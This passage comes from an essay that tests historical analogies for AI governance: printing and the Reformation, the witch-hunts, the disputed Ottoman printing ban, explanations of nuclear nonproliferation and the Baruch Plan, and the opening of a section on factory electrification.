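That effect is large and believable, though distance from Mainz is a less convincing instrument here than in the study of growth. Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, where a prince or city council could often choose a religion against the emperor's wishes. Kings in France and Spain allowed much less of this. Distance from Mainz may therefore partly measure distance from weak central government, and controls can separate the two only to some extent.

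Even at face value, the result is about where the Reformation took hold once it had started. It does not show that the Reformation needed the press to happen. A church council had the Czech preacher Jan Hus burned for heresy in 1415. In the 1420s, before Gutenberg's press, his followers took control of much of Bohemia and held off several crusades. Printing probably allowed a revolt of this kind to spread much further.

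The Reformation also complicates the account of the press's economic effects. The Thirty Years War (1618–1648), in large part a war of religion, depopulated many flourishing German cities and cut the output of German presses by roughly 80 percent. Dittmar does not treat such wars as unrelated to printing, because printers had helped to spread the beliefs people fought over. His figures for the sixteenth century therefore leave out some of the press's later harm.

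### The witch-hunts and Harari's *Nexus*

In *Nexus*, Harari warns that more information need not bring more truth. His main example is the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", which the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in the 1480s. Kramer presented witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and explained how to investigate, torture and convict them. Harari argues that cheap books spread this theory as readily as they spread astronomy. He credits modern science to institutions that rewarded people for finding errors, a view quite close to Johns's.

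In 2024 three sociologists published a statistical test of a very similar story. They looked at when 553 cities and towns in and around the Holy Roman Empire held their first witch trials between 1400 and 1650. Only about a quarter held any. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions of the *Malleus* over the period, when most books had a single edition. When the number of editions from the preceding ten years rose from about one, the average, to nearly three, a city's odds of starting witch trials in a given year rose by about 30 percent.

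This is a modest increase in a small probability, and the evidence for it has a weakness. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in any given year, so the researchers are comparing periods with many editions to periods with few, and anything else that differed between those periods could have contributed. A sharper test is whether cities near the places of publication were more likely to start, and the researchers found no sign of that. They reply that books travel, so distance from the printer is a poor guide to who read them. That is a fair reply, but the finding still depends on timing.

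They also considered whether printers were simply serving towns that already wanted to hunt witches. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489.

Other influences look stronger than the book. A city was more likely to begin trials if places nearby had recently held them, and more likely still if trade routes linked it to other well-connected cities. On one measure of these links, a typical increase went with about thirteen times the odds, although that estimate changes a good deal depending on which other trade measures the model includes. Self-governing cities had nearly six times the odds of other cities, while members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, had less than a fifth of the odds of non-members. The researchers detected no effect of bad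 weather, a popular explanation for the search for scapegoats.

One solid case in which easier access to information spread a murderous falsehood is enough to support Harari's general claim, and Kramer's *Malleus* is such a case. European courts executed around 45,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750. Some of their magistrates used the *Malleus*, and they had it because of printing. Whether the book accounts for 5 percent of the trials or 50 hardly matters to the general claim.

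The evidence doesn't show that printing caused the witch-hunts. Theologians and inquisitors had worked out the new theory of witchcraft before anyone printed it. Manuals then spread it to more officials, many of whom seem to have waited until they saw their neighbours act. The case also doesn't show how often cheap information does more harm than good. *Nexus* warns about what can happen, and readers should not take that as a forecast of what AI will usually do.

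### The Ottoman ban

The best-known story of a government trying to stop the press comes from the Ottoman Empire. In the usual version, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Muslims had no press until 1727, when the sultan allowed the convert Ibrahim Müteferrika to open one in Istanbul. You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* calls this the "canonical" case of resistance to innovation. Destination Innovation, a business website, calls Bayezid's decision "ultimately catastrophic". Suleyman and Bhaskar use the story as an example of failed containment.

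These lessons are hard to reconcile. If demand for books overwhelmed the ban, the Ottomans got their presses and can't have suffered much from lacking them. If the ban instead kept Muslims from printing for 240 years, it was one of the most effective restrictions on a technology in history, whatever harm it did. Both lessons could hold if the ban lasted a long time, did great harm and then failed, but that would be an odd reason to tell a government today that it could not hold back AI for a decade or two.

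Both lessons also assume there was a ban. Kathryn Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story and concluded that it began as a rumour in early modern Europe. Ann Blair (2023), who taught her at Harvard, recounts that the inquiry started when Schwartz was reading for an exam and came across a passing mention of the ban of 1485. Schwartz knew plenty of Ottoman decrees but had never seen that one.

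Earlier writers had mentioned a total of four decrees against printing. Schwartz found evidence that two of them existed, and neither was a ban. In one, from 1588, Murad III ordered his officials to protect European merchants who were selling printed books in Arabic, after local people had seized their stock. The other, from 1727, authorised Müteferrika's press.

Reports of the orders of Bayezid and Selim go back to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who wrote a century after the first supposed order and cited no evidence. Thevet had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic. He was also a careless author, and another man sued him for failing to credit the account of America that Thevet had published as his own. In the late eighteenth century an official of the French royal library mentioned an ordinance of 1515 and referred to some manuscript notes, but nobody knows of any such manuscript,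 and Schwartz suspects that the official was also relying on Thevet. Thevet dated Bayezid's order to 1483, while most modern versions date it to 1485.

The testimony against a ban is better. Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, wrote that the Turks did not print their books but that people were wrong to attribute this to a prohibition. A Jewish press was also operating in Istanbul during Bayezid's own reign, by 1505 and perhaps as early as 1493, according to a Princeton newsletter (2009) that nonetheless repeats the edicts as fact. The Field Guide's account of a ban on all printing throughout the empire is not credible.

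A narrower restriction, on non-Muslims printing in Arabic type, is harder to rule out. In *The Müteferrika Press*, Orlin Sabev (2025) agrees that no archival evidence supports the edicts of 1483 and 1515, but he collects several reports that the authorities imposed this restriction. The French naturalist Pierre Belon heard of it in the 1540s. In 1634 Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector who wanted to start printing in Istanbul, wrote that he would have to set his Arabic text in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type used. Roman is a more persuasive witness than a passing traveller because he was making practical plans. The historian John-Paul Ghobrial has suggested that a restriction of this sort may lie behind the legend.

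Ottoman officials also interfered with print in ways that nobody disputes. They confiscated imported Christian books and foreign editions of the Qur'an well into the nineteenth century, and the legal opinion permitting Müteferrika's press excluded works on Islamic law and theology. Schwartz's finding counts against a general ban, but the state still helped decide who could print what.

### Why Muslims printed so little

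If no law prevented printing, something else must explain the long delay. Schwartz thinks it is misleading to ask why printing was delayed, because the question treats Europe's path as normal and others as departures from it. We can still ask what kept would-be printers from making a living, and Sabev has useful evidence on that.

Demand for printed Arabic books looks weak. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome published handsome Arabic editions of works by Muslim scholars. An eighteenth-century inventory still listed 810 unsold copies of Avicenna's medical encyclopedia and 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid. The French scholar Antoine Galland, who was in Istanbul in the 1670s, saw that a bookseller there had long been unable to sell the printed Avicenna, though he asked much less for it than he was getting for manuscript copies. European printers made many mistakes in Arabic, and readers could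 turn to skilled copyists instead. Müteferrika wrote that earlier plans for a press had failed because nobody knew the craft.

In several other accounts, scribes and religious scholars blocked printing to protect their livelihoods or authority. Some may have, but Başaran shows that scholars and calligraphers were indispensable to the state press in Istanbul in the early nineteenth century, where they edited texts and shaped the look of the books. There is also slight evidence of printing in Arabic script before Müteferrika. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s, made by either the government or forgers.

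The period after 1727 is the nearest thing to a test of whether a ban had held back Ottoman printing. If a ban had been suppressing strong demand, output should have jumped once a Muslim printer had the sultan's permission. But Başaran notes that the press worked only at intervals after Müteferrika died in 1747, and Ami Ayalon writes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. The test is imperfect because the licence excluded religious works, which were probably a large part of the market. Even so, it suggests that the lack of legal permission was not the main obstacle.

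As Blair summarises Schwartz's explanation, the legend lasted because it suited both European writers, who liked a story that made the East look backward, and nineteenth-century Ottoman historians, who liked one in which printing marked the start of a new age that religion had delayed. Bernard Lewis, an influential historian of the Middle East, later gave it scholarly authority. Corrections are now easy to find. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls the claims about 1485 and 1515 unfounded. Roger Pearse collected old quotations on the subject in a blog post, *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), and added a note about Schwartz's article in 2018.

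The ban should not be used as a case in arguments about AI, because it gives no evidence that bans work, that they fail, or that they ruin the countries that impose them. A separate argument, that the Ottomans lost a great deal by going without print, doesn't depend on why they went without it. But it assumes that presses would have done for Istanbul what they apparently did for some European ports. Schwartz's research on Cairo gives grounds for doubting this. Blair and Zeghal report her conclusion that printing took hold there in the nineteenth century because officials, scholars and commercial printers already had uses for it, and that it grew out of the manuscript trade. In Cairo, at least, intellectual and political life did more to create printing than the other way round.

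### Which claims about printing hold up

The safest claims are that printing reached some 200 cities in fifty years and made books much cheaper, and no plausible discovery will change that. It is also fairly safe to say that an early press made a city more likely to turn Protestant, and that printing helped a false theory of witchcraft reach the officials who acted on it. Presses probably helped some commercial cities grow, but the size of the effect could fall anywhere within a wide range.

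All of these effects depended on local conditions: merchants with ships, councils free to choose a religion, courts willing to torture. Sweeping claims about printing fail because they ignore such conditions. The claim that printing caused the Scientific Revolution leaves out the institutions that made books reliable. National figures do not support the claim that printing made Europe rich. The ban often used as an example to argue that nobody can hold back an information technology is itself doubtful.

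For someone thinking about AI, the most useful finding may be that a technology can transform a few places and contribute to wars of religion without having an effect on aggregate productivity that economists can detect five centuries later. So if AI had no visible effect on national statistics for some years, that would be poor evidence that it was doing little, and equally poor evidence of a hidden revolution, since most inventions with no visible effect on the statistics really have done little.

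## Nuclear nonproliferation: a known outcome with rival explanations

Unlike the effects of the stirrup and the printing press, the extent of nuclear proliferation is undisputed. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Scholars disagree about why so few states have the bomb, and anyone who applies the case to AI assumes some explanation, often without noticing.

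### What forecasters expected

Experts in the 1950s and early 1960s expected many more nuclear states. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964 that found the great majority treated further spread as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, was generalising from three countries when he wrote in 1960 that every country able to build atomic weapons had done so. Canada was arguably already an exception, since it had taken part in the wartime bomb project and chosen not to build its own weapons.

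The best-known forecast is John F. Kennedy's warning, at a press conference in March 1963, that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Later writers often present this possibility as a prediction, as a column in the Taipei Times (2025) does. Kennedy was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built its first bomb a few years later, so half the states on the list eventually acquired the bomb. McNamara's larger error was to expect that falling costs would soon lead many more countries to do so.

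Before forecasters overestimated how many countries would build nuclear weapons, American officials underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a widespread belief in Washington that Soviet industry was too backward, and Soviet uranium too poor, for the country to build a bomb quickly. A wartime joke held that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not yet know how to make the suitcase. A 1949 intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one within months of the report.

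The later forecasts may have differed from the outcome because the forecasters were wrong about how many governments wanted the bomb. Or the forecasters may have been right about where things were heading, and their alarm led governments to change course. The Taipei Times column takes the second view, and Herzog (2025) likewise credits a robust nonproliferation regime with limiting the spread to nine states. But that number is consistent with both explanations, so we need to know why particular states held back to choose between them.

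### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Ireland and other states had called for such an agreement since the 1950s, as Gibbons (2021) recounts, but the superpowers took longer to decide that it was in their interest. Under the treaty, states that had tested nuclear weapons promised to negotiate toward disarmament, with no deadline, and not to help others get the weapons. All other members promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear power. Nearly every country has joined.

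The treaty's defenders can point out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because a government set on having the bomb could stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, or leave before testing one, as North Korea did.

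The best statistical evidence comes from a 2016 study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. They first estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then paired "country-years" (one country in one year) that were very similar, including in that likelihood, except that one country had joined the treaty and the other had not. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

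The main objection is that states choose whether to join the treaty. A government that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by signing, so the treaty doesn't explain its restraint. The treaty does restrain a government that wants the bomb, signs under pressure from allies, and then finds that inspections make a weapons programme too risky. It also restrains one that inherits membership from its predecessors and finds that leaving would reveal its plans. Outsiders can't easily tell these governments from uninterested ones, because any government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, and matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure.

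Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such hidden differences would have to be very strong to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible estimate so far, but warns that statistics may never settle the question. Of 13 quantitative studies, six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or get the bomb, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Some of the history supports the objection. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had nuclear weapons programmes and refused for years to join the treaty. Each gave up its programme before joining, South Africa in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In the data they appear as members that don't pursue the bomb, although joining the treaty isn't why they stopped. Iraq raises a different problem. It joined early but ran a secret programme anyway, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

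Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". The treaty became stronger after India's test in 1974, when exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, and again after the discoveries in Iraq, when the IAEA wrote tougher inspection rules that about 140 states have accepted. It probably reduces proliferation, since it gives inspectors access and makes withdrawal awkward for later governments. But a sixfold effect seems too large to credit to the treaty alone.

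### American pressure and protection

The historian Francis Gavin gives much more of the credit to the United States. In "Strategies of Inhibition" (2015), he argues that keeping other states, including allies, from getting the bomb was a central aim of American strategy from the start of the nuclear age. Washington offered military protection to allies that went without nuclear weapons and threatened to abandon those that did not. It also used export controls and sanctions. In his account, the NPT was one of several tools. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its allies in much the same way.

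South Korea and Taiwan fit this explanation well. In the mid-1970s South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could have given it plutonium for bombs, but dropped the purchase after the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure in the 1970s, and again in 1988. Both governments had dangerous neighbours and wanted at least the option of a bomb, so lack of interest can't explain their restraint.

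Sanctions have a poor reputation because Pakistan and North Korea built bombs in spite of them. Nicholas Miller argued in "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014) that this record is misleading. He reasoned that governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions and so never start a weapons programme, which means that Washington imposes sanctions mainly on states with little to lose. Miller found that after American laws made the threat credible in the late 1970s, only states with few ties to the United States began new programmes. The list of sanctioned countries therefore omits the successes and understates the effect of sanctions, whereas treaty statistics may overstate the treaty's effect by counting states that would not have built weapons anyway.

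The explanation based on American power also has exceptions. The United States failed to stop France and Israel, and it tolerated Pakistan's progress in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Sweden was formally neutral when it ended its weapons programme in the 1960s, though some historians think it quietly counted on American protection. Dozens of countries in Latin America and Africa never built a bomb, and the United States did not need to bribe or threaten them.

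### Difficulty, weak demand and luck

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues that many governments have tried to build the bomb and done it badly. By his count in "Botching the Bomb" (2012), seven states launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans mostly blames management. A bomb project needs thousands of scientists and engineers who can work as professionals, but rulers in states with weak institutions tend to interfere, demand quick results and promote loyal people over competent ones.

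This explains well why Iraq and Libya spent so much and achieved so little. It doesn't explain why Japan, Germany and Sweden have no nuclear weapons, since all three can run large technical projects well. Hymans's later group may also look incompetent partly because more capable states had stopped trying and export controls had tightened. His count of early projects also depends on a strict definition. If all seven succeeded, the count must exclude Sweden, which worked towards a bomb for years.

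The simplest explanation is that most governments don't want the bomb. Robichaud puts the most weight on this, noting that about two dozen countries have kept some ability to build one as a hedge but have not built one. Nuclear weapons are expensive and nearly useless in ordinary wars, and acquiring them may lead a neighbour to do the same. A taboo on using them, which grew out of what people learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, has made them even less attractive. An essay in Great Decisions (2026) calls nonproliferation voluntary self-restriction, which countries keep up because they feel safer with it.

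Weak demand partly overlaps with the other explanations, though. A country under American protection has less need for a bomb, and a country has less to fear from neighbours that accept inspections. Demand can also return. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

Luck played some part as well. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, before Iraq's secret nuclear programme had produced a bomb, and the war that followed exposed the programme. If he had waited a few years, Iraq might well have built one, and Iran and Saudi Arabia would have had a strong reason to follow. Nobody knows how many other cases depended as much on luck.

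The explanations probably vary in importance by country. American pressure seems to have been decisive in South Korea and Taiwan, bad management and military defeat mattered more in Iraq, and most governments never had much reason to seek nuclear weapons. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many nuclear states there would be today without the treaty, or without the American alliances.

### What each explanation recommends for AI

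If the treaty was the main reason nuclear weapons did not spread further, governments should negotiate an AI agreement early, even a weak one, and strengthen it when an accident or a discovery makes that possible. Robichaud recommends roughly this, because the nuclear rules took about three decades to become strict.

If American power was the main reason so few states acquired nuclear weapons, the text of an agreement matters less than whether the leading states will reward others for holding back and punish those that don't. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nonproliferation because neither wanted more nuclear states. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an understanding between the United States and China, combined with some benefit, such as access to advanced models, for countries that accept limits. This would do little to restrain the United States and China themselves,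 just as nonproliferation did not restrain the superpowers, which still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

Hymans's explanation is less encouraging for AI. A dysfunctional organisation can fail to build a bomb even with stolen blueprints, but it may have little trouble running a stolen AI model, because the original developer has already done the difficult work. If so, leaked AI models could spread without one of the obstacles that kept nuclear weapons rare.

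Weak demand may be the explanation that applies least to AI, because governments, companies and individuals all want capable AI for ordinary purposes. Restraint might still be possible for specific abilities that few people need and many fear, such as detailed help with making biological weapons. Someone who thinks the world was mostly lucky should not take much confidence in any of these policies from the nuclear record, and should plan for restraint to fail.

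Suleyman calls nuclear weapons a partial exception to the spread of technology, but his readers still need to know what made them one. A government that credits the treaty will try to sign up as many countries as possible, while one that credits American power will concentrate on a few capable states. A government with limited time and diplomatic influence may not be able to do both.

### The Baruch Plan: a missed chance or never feasible?

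A second dispute concerns the years before there was any nonproliferation policy, when only the United States had the bomb. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised chiefly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations. Baruch's version, presented in June, added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan to ban the weapons first, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

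Zaidi and Dafoe provide plenty of support for the view that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. Baruch rewrote the committee's proposal partly out of vanity, saying he would not be a mere "messenger boy". Truman had appointed him largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. Baruch then spent months fighting over the veto, which critics at the time considered irrelevant because other states could act against a treaty violator whatever the UN's rules were. The plan also required the Soviets to reveal their uranium resources at the start, while the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held just two cards and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. A recent post about AI, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026), calls the American side of the bargain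 a "pinky promise".

Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly and expected it to last for years. Negotiators also could not have removed the problem that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to attack the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two countries.

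The evidence about Stalin is limited. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, gave the often-quoted testimony that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but he gave it forty years later. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. Even so, "never feasible" looks closer to the truth than "missed chance". Those who call it a missed chance have to show that the Soviets would have accepted a better offer, and they cannot show that by pointing to American blunders.

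The plan does at least show that, for a few years, senior officials in the only country with the bomb seriously considered handing it over to an international body. That is evidence against the claim that governments would never even discuss such a thing for AI.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Interest in nuclear lessons for AI has continued to grow. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable on the subject in Washington, which it describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The fullest survey of the research is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that draw explicitly on nuclear history to discuss governing AI, then added more from their reference lists. She excluded works that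 barely engage with a nuclear case or make no recommendations about AI, and sorted the remaining 43 by the problem they address.

Some arguments about AI risk draw on the early years of nuclear technology. Katja Grace studied physicist Leó Szilárd's 1930s campaign to keep nuclear fission research secret and found that it had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies got past even the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until they have almost built a powerful system, since their rivals would probably be close behind.

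A second group deals with rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters the others from seizing a decisive lead because it can sabotage their AI projects. Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races and patent races, and find that investing in safety can increase overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

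Works on international institutions most often discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most stress its limits. Inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, but software changes quickly and is hard to see from outside. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than nuclear verification has been, if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

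The remaining works, which Hatz finds quite optimistic, are about domestic safety rules and draw on nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. One proposal would require AI developers to show that certain risks are below a fixed threshold, as nuclear operators must. Others adapt the nuclear industry's rules on liability or accident reporting.

Hatz's main finding is that much of this work doesn't need AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how the two situations differ. It also provides warnings about what might fail, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because serious people once made bolder ones.

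This is a good answer to critics who think a list of differences is enough to dismiss the comparison. But a useful concept or a wider range of options does not make an AI treaty more likely to work. The warnings also depend on getting the causes right. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. That may be good advice, but the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence for it if Stalin would have refused any plan. Researchers who warn that IAEA-style inspections would not work on software rely mainly on facts about software, so the nuclear case adds little.

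Hatz's review includes only works that make recommendations, so it would probably exclude a paper concluding that nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI. The 43 works are therefore evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but not of how often it is useful.

### Objections to the comparison, and replies

Many critics begin by pointing out that AI is not a weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* predicts that most uses will be commercial, and compares AI's contribution to weapons programmes with that of extra physics PhDs, which governments don't regulate like weapons. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, which the NPT accommodates, as one reply notes, but the scale is different. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the economic value of nuclear technology was unclear in its first years, whereas companies around the world already make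 money from AI. Limits on AI would therefore cost much more than limits on nuclear technology did.

Another objection is that governments owned early nuclear technology, whereas tens of firms and countries are developing AI, by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' count. Defenders of the comparison answer that governments could track AI chips somewhat as they track enriched uranium and plutonium. Sastry and colleagues, who develop this idea in another work that Hatz reviews, admit that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model could undermine the controls. The defenders' answer is therefore fairly strong for slowing the training of new leading models but weak for containing existing ones.

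Critics also observe that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. By the time of the NPT, people knew what nuclear weapons did, and inspectors knew which materials and facilities to watch. There is still no comparable agreement on which AI activities are dangerous. Robichaud replies that AI resembles nuclear science in the 1930s, when a few scientists could see the danger and most people would have dismissed it as science fiction. That description is fair, but the 1930s are not a reassuring model, because scientists' attempts to prevent the bomb before anyone had used it failed.

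Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept limits without giving up much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would similarly stop being valuable. If there is none, the leading country will always have something to gain from continuing. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The sabotage proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues is in effect an attempt to create such vulnerability for AI, but it would work only if each power could notice a rival's breakthrough in time and knew where to strike.

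Allowing for these objections, nuclear history gives reasonable support to the claim that governments can slow a technology while it depends on scarce physical inputs, but much less to the claim that they could limit AI to a few actors for eighty years.

### A source case still in progress

Nuclear restraint is also still being tested, above all in Iran, an NPT member. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in a 12-day campaign, and in 2026 they went to war with Iran again. The IAEA has been unable to return to the bombed sites. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the agency had also still not seen a uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling",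 according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

Iran may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. John (2026), in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, described a withdrawal bill whose supporters said in September that membership would bring Iran only losses. The debate was still going on in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

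The war also dominated the treaty's review conference, which brought 130 states to New York in April and May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) explains how it failed. The United States insisted that the final document say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward and called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

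That may be too gloomy. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty survived them. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the meetings of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue rather than a rejection of the treaty itself. Leonardo Bandarra, in The Loop's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, raises the more worrying possibility that governments will keep praising the treaty while trusting it less.

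Iran's next steps could change the lesson people draw from the history of nonproliferation. If Iran leaves the treaty and builds a bomb, those who credit coercion will have to explain why it did so after such a heavy use of force, and those who credit the treaty will have to explain why membership neither protected Iran nor restrained it. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb as soon as possible, so the number of nuclear-armed states might rise above ten. If Iran instead gives up enrichment, force will look more effective than it does in most accounts of nonproliferation.

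It may take years to learn whether an intervention worked. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq's nuclear programme using Iraqi sources, concluded in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that the attack turned a hesitant effort to build a bomb into a determined and secret one, although many people had assumed after the raid that it set Iraq back. Outsiders learned how large the effort was only after the Gulf War, ten years after the raid.

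## Electrification and whether a pattern carries over to AI

The nuclear record is hard to apply to AI because scholars disagree about why so few states built the bomb. Factory electrification is a better case for studying whether a historical pattern carries over to AI, because census figures record the main events and few people dispute what happened. It is also the favourite precedent of those who expect AI to change the economy gradually, since American manufacturers took about forty years to get large gains from electric power. That delay supports a conclusion about AI only if whatever held the factories back will also hold back the users of AI.

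### When a similarity counts

The philosopher Mary Hesse worked out much of the modern account of analogy in a 1966 book on scientific models. She distinguished two kinds of relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* shows in a table with a column for each case. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the cases, such as the fact that Earth and Mars both orbit the sun. Vertical relations connect the facts within one case, such as any link between Earth's having a moon and its supporting life.

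People who argue by analogy tend to list many horizontal similarities. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well be inhabited. His list was accurate, but he did not know which of these features, if any, mattered for life.

A single similarity can be better evidence than such a list. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound, now known as meperidine or Demerol, and saw their tails curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also dull pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and eventually humans confirmed this.

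A closer resemblance between two cases can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like the freezing Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but ancient Mars was probably better for life, because cold makes survival harder.

Hesse therefore required the vertical relation to be causal, and rejected an analogy if the new case was known to lack an essential feature of the source case. Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps this idea but makes it depend on the particular argument. First, the argument must state a clear connection, within the source case, between the shared features and the feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. The connection can be a mathematical proof or a strong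 correlation, but in the history of technology it is nearly always causal.

Under these conditions, most of the differences people list between electrification and AI are irrelevant. A motor is made of metal and a language model is software, but this matters only if it changes whatever caused the delay in the factories. Meeting both conditions shows that the conclusion deserves to be taken seriously, which is less than most people who cite electrification want to show. It doesn't establish how probable the conclusion is.

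### How factories electrified

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, offered an explanation in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). He wrote that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity, but would have been wrong to conclude that it did not matter.

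Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. By 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines, according to David's figures, as cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter post written after his death. Motors had overtaken steam by 1920, and by 1929 they supplied about 78 percent of that power.

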